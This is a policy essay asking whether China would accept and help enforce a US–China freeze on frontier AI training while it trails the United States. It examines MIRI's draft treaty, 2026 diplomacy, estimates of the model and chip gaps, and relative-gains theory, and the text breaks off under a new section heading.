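# Would China help enforce an AI freeze while it is behind? Relative gains, credible promises and compensation

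## The proposal: a US–China freeze on frontier AI that both would police

Under a proposed joint freeze on artificial intelligence (AI), the United States and China would stop building more capable AI and would hold the rest of the world to the same limit. Its proponents fear that companies are close to building AI that humans could no longer control, and they think that only the two strongest AI powers, acting together, could halt the work everywhere. No such agreement exists. The two countries would enter it from unequal positions, because China trails the United States both in its best models and in the chips that models run on. A freeze would halt AI development or set a fixed ceiling on it, while a "pacing" deal, like the one Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for in September 2026, would only slow it down.

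The most detailed version of the idea is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and can do things like write software and answer exam questions. Developers train them by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a network with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's performance. The processing power this takes is called compute. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic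 such as one multiplication. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained. They use compute as a proxy because a developer can estimate it in advance and because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only one that builds the most advanced lithography machines used to make those processors. Scher and colleagues note as a caveat that China has an emerging chip industry of its own.

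A freeze by the two countries alone would not be enough, they argue. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that the next-closest developer would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a US–China freeze that was not enforced elsewhere. They admit that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from today's frontier to a superintelligence. Any fixed ceiling on compute would also become less effective over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and many more companies and governments could afford it.

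### The draft agreement of November 2025

The MIRI draft is a treaty text with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues start from the argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with methods like today's would lead to human extinction, though they think even a 10% chance of that should be enough reason to stop. The halt under the treaty could last decades. They call their numbers best guesses, and they did not expect the treaty to be signed soon because, they write, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025.

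The member states would form a coalition led by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would approve surprise inspections, set the budget and appoint the director of a technical body that does the daily work. Every new council decision would need both members' consent, and either could veto the technical body's actions. In an emergency, the director could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join as ordinary members, and the council could invite some of them into its debates or, later, onto the council.

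The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, with code and data; an American and a Chinese inspector on site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exemptions for uses such as medicine |
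| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The middle row applies in every member country, so a French or Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both a Chinese and an American official at its data centre, and either could refuse.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is slightly below what developers were already using in 2025, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Members could keep using those models. Many are open-weight, meaning their developers have published the parameters and cannot take them back. Because the draft stops new development, the world's best models would for a long time be roughly those that existed on the day it was signed.

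To prevent secret training, members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored sites. A set of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is based on the proposal's training limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Running at a realistic half of their capacity, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an undeclared cluster of that size could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

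Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, using cameras, measuring power and heat, and rerunning some of the work the operator had declared. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and concede that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient, since otherwise the threefold yearly gain would let developers train increasingly capable models without exceeding the ceiling.

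Two further provisions concern countries that stay out. Under the first, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any non-member. Chips would move fairly freely among members, but each transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer later leaves the agreement. With a council of two, Washington could block the sale of lithography machines to China for as long as the freeze lasted. Beijing could also block sales to America's friends, though that power would be less valuable.

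The second is pressure that could escalate to force. If a state or group kept working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then move to other ways "to disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. This applies to members too, and one reason Scher and colleagues give for gathering chips in few places is that other states could disable them more easily if a member kept breaking the rules. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but including it would be awkward because Beijing claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

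### Restraint, inspection and policing

A draft like this makes three separate requests of China, and discussion of "getting China on board" tends to run them together.

China could help enforce the freeze in three ways. The first is restraint: stopping its own companies and laboratories from training models above the ceiling. The second is inspection: letting foreigners verify this, including Americans inside Chinese data centres. The third is policing: making states and firms outside the two powers obey a limit they may not have chosen. A state that keeps the freeze and helps impose it on others is a co-enforcer.

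Countries can accept limits on themselves without agreeing to enforce them on others, and they have done so in earlier treaties. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and accepted thirteen years of inspections at the sites that had made them, but neither agreed to stop other countries from building the same missiles. The NPT goes somewhat further, since the nuclear powers promise not to hand over weapons or help others get them. Scher and colleagues consider that too weak for AI because they think even one superintelligence, built anywhere, would endanger everyone. Under the first article of their proposed treaty, each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other members to prevent such development in non-member states.

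The second half of that phrase is open to broad interpretation. An ordinary member could meet it by standing aside while others applied the pressure, but a member of the Executive Council could hardly do so. It would be voting on surprise inspections, sending officials to approve other countries' training runs, refusing chip sales, and presumably backing the sanctions if the freeze were to have any effect.

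Restraint, inspection and policing also burden a country in different ways. Restraint means forgoing models it would otherwise have built. Inspection reduces secrecy, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. Policing strains relations with other governments, some of them friendly, so a state might agree to limit itself but refuse to coerce a partner. Yet MIRI estimates that without policing, the freeze would gain only a couple of years.

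### What the two governments have agreed so far

Official diplomacy is far from such a freeze. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. At the May summit, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, along with tariff cuts and an extended trade truce.

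In September the White House named the two countries' AI talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and added a channel through which the governments could contact each other about AI incidents. According to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue will cover risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because "artificial" sounds fake to him, and not the far stronger systems that worry MIRI. The Chinese release, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the first a "China-U.S. AI dialogue".

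The incident channel was little more than an intention at that stage. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, the White House gave no starting date, and the two sides had not settled which events would justify a call or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that obliges its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was gloomier and said the September results may already be close to the most that the present relationship allows.

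Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled the preparatory talks, described the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed the direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. The two countries, he said, "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

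Six days later Washington tightened its export controls so that fewer customers could use some advanced chips and servers remotely. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries then met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On the 19th, Xi told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

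Trump told the APEC leaders in a speech that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. A day later, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

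Neither government officially proposes a joint freeze in any of these announcements. The dialogue and the channel include none of the three requests. Neither country has agreed to stop any training, admit the other's inspectors, or hold third countries to a limit. The closest step is the company reporting that Triolo describes, which would be a domestic rule combined with a communication channel between the two countries.

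Scher and colleagues, writing mainly with American objections in mind, list as a drawback of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That lead can look different from Beijing. After Trump's press conference, Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, said that Washington appears to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He was talking about guardrails, which are a much smaller step than a freeze. A freeze would require China to stop while it is second, admit American inspectors to confirm that it has stopped, and use its influence to keep everyone else from advancing. To agree, a Chinese government would need reason to believe that doing this would leave it better off and that the United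 States would still be complying some years later.

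## What a freeze would hold in place, and who would gain from it

Lock-in happens when a deal makes a present gap in power last. Whether a freeze would do this to China depends on what would happen without one. On any measure where China trails, a freeze locks in the gap if it holds the gap near today's size for years when China would otherwise have narrowed it. If the gap would otherwise have grown, the freeze leaves China as far behind as it is today, but less far behind than it would have been.

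Who would gain from a freeze depends on exactly what it covers and on how China's lag would change without a deal. China trails in its best models, its installed chips and its capacity to make more chips, and it may also trail in using AI to do AI research. A freeze could halt progress in one of these areas while it continues in the others.

### The gap in models

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index from many tests, found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and always by between four and fourteen months.

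Most later measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This is a fair stand-in for the national gap, since the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. But 8 points is also roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also finds that the top of the index rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The figures differ because the lag in months counts back to when an American model first reached the Chinese level. It does not measure how long China would need to reach today's best American model.

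Estimates of China's lag depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier on one widely used index. It scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) points out that, because model releases come in steps, the estimated lag is also too long or too short depending on whether the trailing model is matched to the next American model above or below it.

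Test results on hacking tasks do not clearly show the gap narrowing steadily. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The tests differ, so the October figure does not prove that the gap widened again.

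The smallest estimate of the gap between the top American and Chinese models is about 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarized by Fudan University. It can be derived from the March scores in The Next Web (2026), which gives 1,503 for an American model and 1,464 for a Chinese one on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese score. But the scale's starting point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 1.6%. A more useful measure is how often people would prefer the American model, which is about 56% of the time by the usual formula for such ratings. That is close, but it measures which answers people like and may not reflect which model can do harder work.

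These tests cover only released models, and the best system in each country may be one that outsiders cannot test. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that Chinese laboratories have started keeping their best models closed. If that is right, the open-weight lag will become a worse guide to China's position.

### Chips, factories and research done by AI

The gap in chips is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

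Smuggling makes China's chips harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around two million. Stanford HAI (2026) counts 17.1 million worldwide, which would put China's share at about 12%, close to the share above.

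A chip's location does not show who uses it. The smuggling estimate leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI says American rules generally allowed when it wrote. National totals also overstate what any one American company can do, because many firms share the chips. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gave Google about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and China's DeepSeek barely 1%. Training depends on how much compute one project can gather. If Beijing pooled China's tenth of the world's compute, it would have roughly OpenAI's share on those figures, and the American lead of seven to one would be a poor guide to who could train the bigger model.

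China's position is weakest in chipmaking. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors on a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, and American controls on chipmaking machines will probably keep it there until at least 2030. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, is the tighter limit for now. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

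These on-paper figures leave out Huawei's less mature software, which makes its real position worse, and its skill at linking hundreds of chips into one system, which makes it better. Nvidia is also only part of the American side. Google's own chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, more than double what Huawei will make all year. But the factories behind the American lead are mostly in Taiwan, so Washington's advantage in chipmaking comes partly from its allies.

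Nobody seems to have measured research automation in both countries on the same scale. The argument that it favours the United States comes mainly from Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls on chip sales to them. Anthropic argues that finding better training methods takes experiments, which need compute, so the country with more chips finds more improvements. It adds that once models do much of the research, a better model also helps to build its successor, so a lead in chips becomes a growing lead in models. This is plausible, but Anthropic's paper gives no figure for how strong the effect is today. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research run from 2028 to 2033.

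### Four designs and one example

"Freeze" can describe different deals. One would stop everything as it stands, with no new models or chips. Another would set a single ceiling on training for both countries, below what either has already done. A third would let both keep growing at the same rate. A fourth would slow both down, with each country's limit set to keep the American lead the same size. The third and fourth are pacing deals, but Beijing would have the same question about them.

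These numbers are illustrative. The best American model scores 160 on a capability index and the best Chinese one 152. With no deal, each country's best model gains 14 points a year, 7 from more compute and 7 from better methods. Both countries start with equally good methods, so the current gap comes entirely from compute. Over the two years, Chinese laboratories also make a discovery worth 4 points, which the Americans have not copied by the end. The ceiling in the second design allows a model that would score 146 today in either country. In the third and fourth designs, compute grows at half its usual pace.

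| After two years | US best | China best | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 188 | 184 | 4 |
| Stocks frozen as they stand | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| One low ceiling, research into methods stopped | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| One low ceiling, research allowed | 160 | 164 | –4 |
| Equal growth in compute | 181 | 177 | 4 |
| Slowdown sized to keep the lead | 181 | 173 | 8 |

China's discovery would have halved the gap. A freeze on stocks leaves no new model to use it in, and so locks in the lead of 8.

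The low ceiling gives opposite results depending on whether research continues. If research stops, no new model can surpass the old ones, and the result is the same as freezing stocks. If research continues, better methods add 14 points in two years, and any laboratory can train a model that scores 160, which matches the best American model from before the deal. The Chinese discovery then puts China ahead. The United States has more chips, but the ceiling stops it from using the extra ones in training.

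If both countries may increase their compute at the same rate, the lead stays where it would have been with no deal, because the limit applies only to compute and China still benefits from its discovery. The terms look less even when measured by the absolute gap in compute. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units and China with 10, and both may grow by half each year. After two years they have 162 and 22.5, so the ratio is unchanged but the gap has grown from 62 units to almost 140. China would also gain nothing from permission to add chips it could not make or buy.

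To keep the lead at 8 points, the fourth design has to offset China's discovery by allowing it less compute, which punishes China for good research. Measured in months, the lead grows, because 8 points take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year but about nine months at 10.5. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which would be 14 to 28 points at 14 points a year. It was arguing for tighter chip controls and against the copying of American models, and a slowdown was not part of that argument. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington would bring the same aim to a negotiation about pace.

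### What the MIRI ceiling would take from the United States

The MIRI draft is closest to the third row of the table, which combines a low ceiling with a ban on research into better methods. Scher and colleagues do not argue at length why it would cede the American lead, but a possible reason is that, by their numbers, developers in both countries have already passed the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, some of them not by much. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about five times.

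The biggest American runs used far more compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative, against about 6 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese model of January 2026. To repeat these runs under the treaty, Kimi's developer would have to cut its compute to about a sixth, and xAI to about a five-hundredth. The United States loses more from the ceiling because it gives up the ability to train on a scale that China cannot yet match, and in that sense gives up its lead in future models.

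A freeze would still preserve much of the American advantage, because the existing models that members may keep using include the American ones, which are better and mostly closed. An American company can download and run the best Chinese open-weight models, but a Chinese company cannot download GPT-5.5.

The second remaining advantage is the chips to run those models. Once nobody can train a better model, a country gets more out of AI by running more copies of existing models or giving each copy more time to work on a problem, and both take chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year while its computing power grew 2.6 times.

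The MIRI draft treaty tracks new chips but doesn't stop their production, and at 2026 rates Nvidia would add about 25 times as much computing power each year as Huawei. The treaty would therefore freeze the gap in models while the gap in the ability to use them kept growing. Xi Jinping's advisers might see this as a worse deal than a full freeze, which would also stop chip stocks from growing. The treaty allows members to trade chips, and any bargain over compensation would have to settle how much of the gap China could close by buying them.

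### The same freeze under two trends

The example so far assumes that China is catching up. If it is, a full stop hurts its relative position, because the American lead stays at 8 points instead of falling to 4.

Suppose instead that China makes no discovery and that American models become good enough at research to triple what better methods add in the United States, from 7 points a year to 21, while China stays at 7. With no deal, the Americans reach 216 and the Chinese 180, so the American lead grows from 8 points to 36. Either freezing stocks or setting the low ceiling and stopping research would hold the lead at 8. China would be far better off with either deal than with none, even though the same terms locked it in behind the United States in the earlier case.

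The other designs would protect China much less. Under the low ceiling with research allowed, the Americans could train a model that scores 188 and the Chinese one that scores 160, a lead of 28. Equal growth in compute leaves the lead at 36, because the Americans did not pull ahead through compute. The slowdown sized to keep the lead protects China no better if the agreed lead is only a minimum. A Chinese government that feared runaway American research would therefore want the ban on research, which is the part of the MIRI draft that scientists would probably resent most.

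Beijing would have to choose without knowing which of the two futures it faced. If it cared only about the average size of the gap, it would prefer the full stop once it saw more than a one-in-eight chance of the second future. The exact odds mean little because the numbers are invented, but the asymmetry behind them seems real. A country that is seven months behind can gain at most seven months by catching up, but it could fall much further behind.

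Chinese models seem to have followed American ones at a fairly constant distance, though the distance depends on the test. There is decent evidence that they are catching up. The gap in AISI's figures narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the summer of 2026 a breakout period in which GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 became capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic rich. But other estimates suggest otherwise. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Signal and Syntax, and Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The AI Futures Project expected the gap to stay about the same size.

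The chip figures are clearer. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. China is becoming more self-sufficient even as it falls further behind. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has become the leading source of computing power inside China, at least on rated performance, partly because official Nvidia sales had paused.

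These two trends can coexist for as long as a follower can make up for fewer chips by copying. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories do this partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Copying works well when the leader's improvements reach the public within months. It would work less well if American companies kept their best models to automate their own research, and the gap in chips could then lead to a gap in models. The public figures don't show this happening yet. On these figures alone, the trend in models without a deal is roughly flat, but there is a serious risk that it turns against China before 2030.

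The length of the freeze matters too, since the MIRI halt could last for decades. Huawei hopes to make up for its weaker factories mainly by stacking layers of circuits, and its first AI chips made this way should arrive in 2030. China's memory makers expect to be producing far more by then. For the rest of this decade, a halt would probably protect China from the effects of its weakness in chips, but one still in force in 2040 might keep China behind when it could otherwise have caught up. A long halt would hurt China less if its factories could keep improving in the meantime, which the draft seems to allow, subject to Washington's veto on imported chipmaking machines.

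## The relative-gains argument and its critics

A government may reject a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit its rival more. If a freeze made China safer than it would otherwise be but helped the United States more, China would gain in absolute terms and lose in relative terms. International relations scholars debated through the 1980s and 1990s how much a relative loss should worry a state.

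### Why a state might refuse a profitable deal

The scholars who worried most were realists, who explain politics between states mainly by power and insecurity. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern version of realism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from the absence of a world government, which is all realists mean by "anarchy". A company whose partner attacks or robs it can go to the police, but a state has only its own strength and whatever allies stay loyal.

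States in this position want above all to survive, and none can be sure that a trading partner won't later become an enemy. Strength is also relative, since an army that could stop a neighbour last year may fail once the neighbour has doubled its own. Waltz concluded that when an insecure state is offered a deal that would benefit both sides, it must ask which side will gain more. If one state gains twice as much as the other, it could use the extra to harm the other. In 2000 Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons had changed how some states protect themselves, but that each still had to look after itself.

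In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Joseph Grieco (1988) used the relative-gains argument against the liberal institutionalists, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought international institutions could help, mostly by making it harder to cheat. Grieco replied that they had overlooked a second obstacle, because a state may reject a deal that everyone would honour if it expects others to gain more. On his account, states are "defensive positionalists" that care less about getting ahead than about not falling behind, and their basic aim is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities".

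The 1993 border agreement between China and India shows how the relative-gains argument applies to a deal that preserves the status quo. The agreement confirmed a line that China had largely imposed on India. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, counts it as a relative loss for India, which got less than it wanted while China kept what it had. Goodwill followed, but the post treats that as an added benefit that did not change the division of land. An AI freeze would also preserve the status quo, but with China as the disadvantaged side.

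The post goes further and claims that all gains are relative, because anything states might fight over can be divided, and more for one means less for the other. This fits territory and the lead in AI, but it fits less well with protection from an AI that nobody controls, since China's protection does not reduce America's.

### Grieco's formula, with numbers

Grieco wrote the realist view as an equation for how much a deal is worth to a state:

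U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's gain and W is its partner's, so W − V is the gap in the partner's favour. The coefficient k is how sensitive the state is to that gap, and Grieco thought it was above zero even between allies. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for the gap. Having no deal counts as zero, so the state accepts if U is above zero.

Suppose a freeze is worth 6 to China and 10 to the United States. The gap is 4, so the freeze's value to China is U = 6 − 4k, where k is the weight Beijing puts on the gap. If Beijing did not care about the gap (k = 0), the freeze would be worth the full 6. At k = 1 it would be worth 2, and at k = 1.5 it would be worth nothing. Above 1.5, China would refuse the freeze even though it would gain 6 in absolute terms.

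The same equation gives the smallest gain China would accept for any level of k, as a share of what the United States gains:

| China's k | China's gain must exceed this share of the American gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A very sensitive state would therefore accept only nearly equal deals. A small transfer can also make a deal acceptable to a much more sensitive state. If the United States handed China one unit of its gain, China would gain 7 and the United States 9. The gap would shrink from 4 to 2, and China would accept at any k below 3.5 instead of 1.5.

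The equation also allows a state to prefer a deal that leaves it worse off in absolute terms. Suppose a low ceiling on training sets China back by 2 and the United States by 10, because the United States gives up larger training runs than China could do anyway. For China, U = −2 + 8k, which is positive when k is above 0.25, so a Chinese government that cared enough about its relative position could sign the freeze. If the United States were equally sensitive, its U would be −10 − 8k, and it would refuse unless it had some other reason to sign.

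In *Neo-institutional realism*, the Dutch political scientist Robert Lieshout (1992) pointed out that Grieco's equation is less strict than his wording. Grieco writes that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k, the state's sensitivity to the gap, is 0.7, the equation gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. The result is positive, so the state accepts. Lieshout is right that the two do not match, but the equation is still more useful for AI because it allows for a China that dislikes the gap and signs anyway.

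His more important complaint is that Grieco compares the two partners with each other but doesn't compare the deal with what would happen without it. The gains from a freeze have to be measured against the no-deal trend. In the invented scores used earlier, a full stop that held the American lead at 8 points was a relative loss of 4 for China if it was catching up, and a relative gain of 28 if American research was pulling away. A realist who was sure that American research was pulling away would therefore advise China to sign.

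### What would make China care about the gap

Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, to be higher between long-standing adversaries than between old friends, and higher over security than over trade. He also expected it to be higher if the state's relative power had been declining, or if states could easily turn gains into more strength in the same field or use that strength in other fields.

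Most of these factors point to a high k in AI. The United States and China are rivals, and both treat AI as a security matter. If models can speed up AI research, a lead today helps produce a lead tomorrow. Strength in AI also carries over to other fields more easily than strength in, say, shipbuilding, because the same model can write software, look for weaknesses in computer networks and help design weapons.

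The evidence on whether China is declining relative to the United States is mixed. Its lag behind the best American models has been roughly steady, but its chip output is falling further behind Nvidia's. Copying also lowers k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, because a follower that can reproduce most of the leader's improvements within months has less to fear from being second.

The value of k is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it directly. Inferring a high k from a Chinese refusal and then using it to explain that refusal is circular. The next objection is an attempt to avoid this problem by identifying what determines k.

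### Powell: a gap matters if someone can use it

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, thought realists and institutionalists disagreed because they started from different assumptions. Realists assumed that states dislike others gaining more than they do, institutionalists did not, and each side then predicted the behaviour it had assumed. Powell borrowed a better method from economics. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it faces a hundred competitors or none, and they explain differences in its behaviour by differences in its circumstances.

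Powell's model does the same for states. His states want only their own absolute gains, but they can also fight. A state that has gained more than its rival can use the advantage to win. If the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make it a real option, an unequal deal becomes dangerous for the state that gains less, and cooperation breaks down. If the losses would be too high, the gap has no military use and the same deal holds. Concern for relative gains is therefore a result of the model, and it can be strong in one situation and absent in another. Powell later argued more generally that the debate had mistaken an effect of insecurity for its cause.

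A simplified example puts his idea in Grieco's terms. Suppose each unit of American advantage makes Washington 2 percentage points more likely to coerce China later, and that coercion would lower China's payoff by 50. Each unit of advantage then lowers China's expected payoff by 1, so k = 1, and the freeze with gains of 6 for China and 10 for the United States is worth 2 to China. If each unit raised the chance by 4 points, k would be 2 and the freeze would be worth −2. If Washington could not use its strength in AI to coerce China, k would be zero.

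The question then becomes what the United States could do to China with a lead in AI, rather than how jealous Beijing is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against an American race to superintelligence, gives two conditions for a lead to be decisive. The lead would have to produce a very fast jump in military ability, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one. It would also have to leave China unable to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation.

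A freeze that worked would prevent both. China would then face a lead in roughly today's models, which, as far as anyone has shown, cannot disarm a nuclear power. The same 8-point gap should therefore worry Beijing less in a freeze than in a race, where it might grow into a much larger one. This is probably the best reply to the lock-in fear on the realists' own terms. It is weaker if the leading power could leave the freeze quickly and use its larger stock of chips. The leader could also still use its lead in smaller ways during a freeze, such as by running more copies of a hacking model.

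Chinese nuclear thinking offers some support for Powell. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on both sides being vulnerable to each other. For decades China accepted having far fewer warheads than the United States on roughly that basis. Its recent nuclear build-up suggests that Beijing may now be less comfortable with a large gap, or less sure that its smaller force would survive an attack.

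### Snidal: the number of rivals

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains hinder cooperation when there are only two states. He argued that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of competitors grows, because a state that signs an unequal deal falls behind its partner but gains on every state that stayed out.

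Suppose China compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals, and k is its sensitivity to the difference. If the United States is the only rival, a deal that gives China 6 and the United States 10 is worth 6 − 4k to China. Now suppose there is also a bystander that counts as much as the United States in the average but gains nothing from the deal. The rivals' average gain falls to 5, which is less than China's 6, so the deal is worth 6 + k and China would accept it however large k is.

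AI has no bystander that large. Epoch AI estimates that the United States holds around four-fifths of the AI computing power outside China. If Beijing weighted its rivals by their computing power, their average gain would be 8 and the deal would be worth 6 − 2k to China. China would accept at any k below 3, twice the earlier limit. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. Some of the rest of the computing power belongs to American allies. The calculation also counts outsiders' gains as zero, which might change if the two powers imposed the freeze on them.

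Snidal himself allowed for this case, writing that relative gains could still shape who cooperates with whom when a few states matter far more than the rest.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma before the states began comparing their gains. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Whether an AI freeze is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether China would want to race even if it knew that the United States had stopped.

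### A danger both countries share

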